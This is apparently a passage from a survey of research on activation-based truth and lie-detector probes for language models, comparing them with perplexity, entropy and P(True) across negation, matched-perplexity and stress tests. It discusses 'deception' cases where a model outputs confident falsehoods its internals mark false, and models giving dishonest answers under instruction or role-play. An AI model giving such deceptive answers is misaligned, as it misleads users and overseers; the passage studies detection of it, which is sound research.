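Long answers mix true and false claims, so one score for the whole text is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored each name, date or citation separately. They had Claude 4 Sonnet check and label these details using web search, then trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations at each token. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with those of two untrained scores, perplexity and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token). LongFact asks for long, detailed answers, HealthBench consists of medical conversations, TriviaQA needs only short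 answers, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Test | 8B: perplexity | 8B: entropy | 8B: classifier | 70B: perplexity | 70B: entropy | 70B: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.864 |

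On long answers, the classifier was clearly better than entropy for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. On short trivia answers from the smaller model, entropy, which requires no training, did slightly better.

A likely reason is that a long answer could include many different facts. In a list of famous chemists, "Marie Curie" may have a low probability only because many other names could have come next. A trivia question has one right answer, so a low probability there is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact. Obeso and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

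The classifier is also not ready to use on its own. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of correct details, it caught 59% of the false ones in the 8B model's LongFact answers and 65% in the 70B model's. A stronger version, which also adjusts the language model's weights, caught 68% and 72%. Errors in the labels make these figures less certain. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

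### Why the two disagree

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident the model and the classifier each were when the model gave a false answer a high probability and the classifier marked it as false. It found that these disagreements can seldom be described as the model hiding a truth it has stored.

They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models from before the current generation, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false statements (CREAK). For BoolQ and CREAK, the output score was the probability of "true" against "false", which makes it a relative of P(True). They sorted the disagreements into three types:

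- **Confabulation.** The model gives a wrong answer a high probability, while the classifier is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity.** One side is confidently right where the other is unsure, and which side is right varies from question to question.
- **"Deception".** The classifier is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they don't claim that the model intends anything.

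Most disagreements were of the first two types. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the classifier also made many errors of its own.

The classifier was more accurate than the output score in all six combinations of model and test, but the size of its lead varied widely. With GPT-J, the classifier scored 62.5% to the output score's 61.8% on BoolQ, 88.6% to 84.1% on SciQ, and 71.0% to 50.4% on CREAK. The output score on CREAK was no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed that result a lot.

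They attribute much of the classifier's advantage to calibration. GPT-J's classifier was well calibrated, but GPT-J's own output was poorly calibrated on two of the three tests. Their training should produce this difference, because the classifier learns from how often answers are correct, while the language model learns from how often people write them.

Heterogeneity means that combining the two can help. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average:

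P(combined) = *λ* × P(classifier) + (1 − *λ*) × P(output)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.45 while the output gives it 0.90. With *λ* at 0.5, the average is 0.675, so the combination picks the right answer even though the classifier alone would have rejected it. Averaging would not help if the classifier and the output made the same mistakes. With *λ* chosen on 500 labelled examples, the combination beat the classifier in four of the six cases. The largest gain was on SciQ with GPT-J, from 88.6% to 90.5%, and the other gains were below one percentage point.

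### Giving the output labels too

All these classifiers learned from labelled examples, but most of the output scores didn't use any. Labels help in choosing the layer and setting the threshold, and the threshold alone added nearly nine points to SAPLMA's accuracy on OPT's sentences. They also let the classifier learn which features to ignore, such as length, whereas a raw probability reflects them all. To find out how much the internal states themselves contribute, we need to train a classifier on the output with the same labels.

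In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL further on correct answers, so that both it and the classifier had learned from labels, and then used its output as before. The classifier on the original model was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ, but the retrained model's output was more accurate by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

A less drastic correction than retraining the whole model is to keep the token probabilities as they are and train a small classifier on summaries of them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, including one of this kind that uses the mean, minimum, variance, trend and entropy of an answer's token log-probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. The text-only control compares the wording of the answers and uses nothing from the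 model.

| Score | Labels? | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | No | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| P(True) | No | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Text-only control | No | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA (linear version) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Using labels greatly improved the log-probabilities' scores, but SAPLMA still scored much higher. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with truth, since the text-only control did just as well on HaluBench. The figures also need some caution because the paper's description of HaluBench gives the text-only control a score of about 0.50, not 0.77. On a third set, RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied, SAPLMA scored 0.46 and average log-probability scored 0.52, so neither was useful.

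None of these studies used labelled statements to fit a correction for length and word frequency, but the simple model of signal and spread suggests how much one could help. In the earlier illustration, after the trend with length was removed, true sentences scored 3.76 nats higher on average and the AUROC was 0.67. Reaching 0.90 with the same average lead would require cutting the remaining spread from 6 nats to about 2.1. Labels could be used to find the best weights for length and word frequency, but two sentences with the same log-probability, length and frequency total would still get the same score, even if one were true and the other false. A classifier with 4,096 inputs could give them different scores.

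A trained output score can also use more than probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier on everything they could collect without reading the model's internal states: the text of the question and answer, token probabilities, how well repeated answers agreed and, in some cases, the model's stated confidence. They then measured how much the internal states added. One task was to recall the official codes of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

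| Task and model | Outputs | Internal states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Codes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On the first task, a classifier trained on the internal states alone has a high AUROC, but the internal states add almost nothing to the outputs. This task was unusually easy to do from the outputs, though. The same codes could appear in training and testing, and the code alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, so a classifier could do very well by memorizing which codes don't exist. The multiple-choice results are more informative. The internal states did slightly better there than all the outputs together, and using both was better than using either.

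Even within one experiment, the answer depends on the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model's internal states early in its reasoning predict whether its final answer to a logic puzzle will be right. Using the first 48 tokens, a classifier trained on these states reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the tokens' log-probability. But on a further 1,164 puzzles, log-probability combined with simple facts about the puzzle did about as well as the classifier. Much of the classifier's earlier advantage may therefore have come from recognising hard puzzles.

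Difficulty can't fully explain its accuracy, because the classifier also scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs of answers to the same puzzle. But a second language model, which Kirin trained to make the same prediction from the visible text, did about as well. Similarly, Obeso and colleagues found that their stronger classifiers, each built on one model, could also detect false details in text that other models had written, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. A classifier that works on another model's text can't be relying on that model's internal states, so at least part of its accuracy must come from the wording of the text.

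## Do internal-state classifiers escape the influence of probability?

A classifier that reads a model's activations could still be relying on probability, because the activations contain information about how probable a sentence is. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) predicted a sentence's average log-probability per token from a weighted sum of the activations at its last token. In six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, these predictions explained between 51% and 68% of the variation in log-probability between sentences. True sentences are more probable than false ones in many datasets, so a classifier trained on true/false labels could classify many sentences correctly using only this information.

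A classifier trained on a model's internal states need not copy the model's log-probability. Wang and colleagues trained one to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.47 with log-probability. It did better than log-probability on grammar and worse at telling plausible events from implausible ones, whereas a copy would have matched log-probability on both tasks.

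Truth classifiers usually beat log-probability, so they can't be plain copies of it. But they could be measuring something close to it, such as how well the words of a sentence go together after adjusting for length and word frequency. Marks and Tegmark call this "close association", as between "Beijing" and "China". A classifier that measured association would beat raw log-probability on ordinary facts but would still rate a popular myth as true. To tell whether a classifier measures association or truth, we need to test it on sentences in which the expected words make the statement false.

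### Likely and unlikely endings

Marks and Tegmark trained classifiers on probability alone and tested them on truth. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages, one of which begins to describe a market report on women's sweaters, make no clear factual claims, so a classifier can separate the two groups only by how expected the last token is, or by something correlated with it.

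These classifiers labelled the statements about Spanish words accurately, because the true statements in that collection tend to be more probable. They did worse than guessing on some other collections, especially those where "not" makes the false statements more probable than the true ones. Classifiers trained on number comparisons that use "larger" or "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", labelled more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2.

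The shared wording of the statements can't explain that last result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a control classifier that receives only the words of each statement. Trained on the same number comparisons, it scored 0.49 on the Spanish statements, which is chance level, while the classifiers that used activations scored 0.97.

The feature that separates likely endings from unlikely ones isn't enough to separate true statements from false ones, and the activations contain something more. But a classifier trained on true and false statements in which probability and truth go together could still use both. The control is also a fairly crude test of probability. The 100th most likely token will often break the sentence, so the control classifier may have learned to spot broken text rather than to notice that "Beijing" goes with "China".

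Another experiment by Marks and Tegmark is harder to explain. The weights of a linear classifier define a direction in the space of the model's activations. They shifted the activations along this direction while the model was labelling Spanish statements as TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

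In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction found from likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth overall. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because probability and truth are closely linked in the Spanish statements, but they leave the question open. The result also depends on how the direction is found. Subtracting the average activations of one group of statements from those of the other gave the scores above, but with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, the likely-ending direction scored only 0.05 and 0.08.

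### Statements with "not"

Negation is a good test because it reverses the truth of a statement while leaving most of its associations in place. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, on LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated versions of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and of the statements about companies. The table gives the percentage of statements labelled correctly at three late layers of the 60-layer model.

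| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Facts, negated | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Facts, negated, after training on negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, plain | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies, negated, after training on negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A classifier that scored 82.1% on plain facts and ignored "not" entirely would score about 17.9% on negated ones. This one scored 37.3%, roughly midway between that and guessing. Adding other negations to the training data helped less than one might hope, even though the data now also included the plain version of each test statement. The classifier had been trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true" and still often got the negated version wrong.

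Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier had learned a property that merely accompanied truth in its training data. They compare it to an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal and so label a cow on a beach as a camel.

They think the problem is worse for truth than for cows, because researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence. This excludes debatable claims, such as that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. Among the remaining statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so a classifier that learned any of these instead would pass the usual tests. I think popular myths partly solve this problem, since we can confidently label them false even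 though many people believe them.

 They can't separate truth from scientific consensus, though.

Marks and Tegmark responded by training classifiers on statements together with their negations. Association then indicates truth in half of the examples and falsehood in the other half, so it no longer helps predict the labels. The classifiers generalised better after this, mostly because they improved on other negated statements.

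Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out why classifiers trained only on plain statements fail. They describe the activations of a statement as approximately

**a** = **m** + *τ***g** + *τp***h**

Here **m** is the average for the topic, *τ* is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction **g** points from false to true for both kinds of statement, while **h** does so only for plain statements and points from true to false for negated ones, which is the pattern association would produce.

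Among plain statements, true and false differ along **g** + **h**, so a classifier trained only on these will tend to use that direction. Among negated statements, they differ along **g** − **h**. The classifier's ability to separate them therefore depends on

(**g** + **h**) · (**g** − **h**) = |**g**|² − |**h**|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the classifier can only guess on negated statements. If **h** is stronger, it gets most of them wrong. Training on both plain and negated statements isolates **g**, which separated true from false across both with an AUROC of 0.98 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data.

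The strength of **h** depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a classifier on plain statements about cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The classifiers from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they scored the false statement higher in nearly every pair of one true and one false statement. Those from the middle layers worked on both kinds. At layer 7, **h** accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and **g** for about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, and **g** dominated after that.

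This can't be the whole explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which come from late layers. Their model was older, and their training statements were more varied than a single template about cities. Model size also seems to matter. When Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the classifier scored 0.07 on the 13B model and 0.55 on the 70B model, according to *How High Is 0.6?*. The 13B classifier did little better than a control that used only the wording, which scored 0.00 because the words that make a "larger than" statement true make the matching "smaller than" statement false.

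### False statements as expected as true ones

Servedio and colleagues tried to remove the link between probability and truth rather than reverse it. They used collections of false statements whose perplexity was close to or below that of the true ones, so a classifier that only tracked perplexity would do no better than guessing. The table shows the percentage of statements that SAPLMA, using the 16th layer of Llama 2-7b, labelled correctly on each topic left out of training.

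| Topic | Matched statements | Original test | Matched test | Matched test, after training on matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Inventions | 336 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Companies | 326 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Chemical elements | 118 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| Animals | 116 | 78.8 | 58.4 | 63.2 |
| Average | | 83.2 | 74.5 | 76.9 |

The 74.5% is the best evidence here that the classifier uses more than probability. That classifier was trained on the original data, where true statements probably had lower perplexity on average, so any reliance on probability would have lowered its score on the matched test. The 76.9% is harder to interpret because false statements in the matched data often have the lower perplexity, and a classifier trained on that data could have learned to use that difference.

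The drop of nearly nine points may mean that the original classifier relied partly on probability. But the matched data leaves out absurd falsehoods, and plausible ones are harder for any method to detect, even one that measures only truth. Retraining on the matched data recovered only 2.4 points, which suggests that misleading patterns in the original data weren't the main problem, although the matched collection is much smaller, which could also have limited the gain. Most of the drop comes from statements about animals, inventions and companies, and the figure for animals has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

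The classifier did much worse on answers that the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. They trained the classifier, SAPLMA, on answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested it on answers to questions from another. At the best layer, it labelled 59.4% of answers correctly for Llama 2-7b and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b, and tuning the threshold didn't help.

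They chose questions with mixed answers, assuming that the model has some knowledge of the fact but sometimes gets it wrong. But a model that hasn't learned the fact and is guessing between two candidates would also give mixed answers, and a classifier would then have nothing to find. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how the classifier would do on all of a model's answers, but it does show how little the classifier helps on the questions where the model's answers are least reliable.

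### Making the wrong answer more likely

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then gives the wrong answer to the next question a higher probability than the right one. A classifier that measured probability in context would have an AUROC near 0.

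They built two more tests in the same way. In one, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the other, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one doesn't. For example, when the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the wrong answer is "[11]" and the right one is "(13)". The table gives AUROCs for some of the classifiers, described by their training data.

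| Training data | Wrong answer more likely | Character believes wrong answer | Wrong answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
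| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts in chat format, plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The classifier trained on plain and negated facts, following Marks and Tegmark and also Bürger and colleagues, ranked the right answers higher almost every time, even though the model gave them lower probability. This is strong evidence that the classifier doesn't measure probability in context. It might still respond to associations that hold in text generally, since a few wrong examples don't change how often people write that Paris is in France. Its training on negated statements makes this explanation less likely.

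The classifier that scored 0.399 was trained differently. Its training examples were the same true statements placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the labels depended on the instruction rather than on whether the statement was true. A true statement is also less probable after an instruction to be dishonest, so probability could help predict the labels, and training did not penalize the classifier for using it.

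Every earlier classifier that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed at least one of the three tests. When the wrong answer was the one that followed the instruction, the classifier trained on plain and negated facts ranked it above the right answer 93% of the time. The model probably also gives a lower probability to answers in the wrong format, so this test may not fully separate whether an answer follows the instruction from how probable it is. Jayabahu (2026) notes more generally in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that when two labels agree on every training example, the classifier could be measuring either one, and that a score below chance doesn't mean the activations no longer contain information about truth.

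The last row of the table shows von Klinski and colleagues' own classifier. They added questions to its training data where the model must give the wrong answer, which made that answer more than 99 times as likely as the right one. Its perfect scores aren't surprising, because they designed the training data around these problems. Answers from characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians are a better test. When the true and false answers both followed the same character's prompt, the classifier scored 0.976, while the earlier classifiers scored between 0.325 and 0.901.

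There are probably more confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, a classifier that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the characters' answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

A classifier can be free of probability in this sense and still work best on text familiar to the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by changing how statements look without changing the facts they're about. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and reordered their words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four sets of statements and questions.

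They trained new classifiers on each altered version of the data, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether a classifier trained on plain statements would still work on negated ones. If a classifier trained on misspelled statements can't separate the true ones from the false ones, the information is probably missing from the activations, or at least hard to extract.

Haller and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to test a linear classifier, a SAPLMA-style network and P(True), which asks the model for a verdict after six worked examples. All three had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original form, but their AUROCs fell as average perplexity rose. P(True) was the least robust in this test, with a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.46 for the network and −0.43 for the linear classifier (a more negative slope means a faster decline).

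That order doesn't hold for every model. The network's slope ranged from −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. But P(True) became slightly more robust in larger Llama models.

We can't tell from these slopes whether the classifiers measure probability, because we would expect a decline either way. If an alteration lowered every statement's log-probability by exactly 10 nats, true and false statements would keep their order, and a classifier that perfectly copied log-probability would have the same AUROC as before. But real typos lower the log-probability of some statements much more than others, which widens the spread and reduces that classifier's AUROC. Typos can also garble a name so badly that the model no longer connects it with the right city, which would hurt a classifier that measured only truth.

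Some details count against a simple link with perplexity. Translation markedly reduced the network's AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation didn't markedly reduce AUROC or measurably raise perplexity, which fits the evidence that the problem with negated statements lies in classifiers that haven't been trained on them, not in the model's activations. Haller and colleagues also found that school and university subjects with lower initial perplexity weren't always more robust. US history questions had fairly low perplexity but their AUROC fell sharply, while AUROC fell less for electrical engineering, which started with higher perplexity.

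### Counting, arithmetic and invented places

Classifiers can also fail on statements made of familiar words when checking the statement takes several steps. In tests by Poulis and colleagues, classifiers trained on single statements about cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", although the model had the facts needed to check them. A classifier trained on these counting statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on counting statements with only two cities reached 0.57 on the longer lists.

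Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. At layer 25, true and false sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, were easy to separate, but they overlapped more with two operations, and more still with three. A classifier trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributed to these failures, because the harder statements are also longer.

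A classifier with only two labels has to call every statement true or false, even one about something the model has never encountered. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They found that two-label classifiers often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. Common linear classifiers also transferred poorly between subjects such as cities, medicines and word definitions, and in some settings they did worse than simply asking the model.

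Their own method has a third label for statements that the model's training doesn't establish as true or false. They found a separate signal for these statements in the activations, and they found that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of a single scale. With an ordinary classifier, as with sentence probability, a low score for a statement about an obscure town could mean that the statement is false or that the model has never learned anything about the town.
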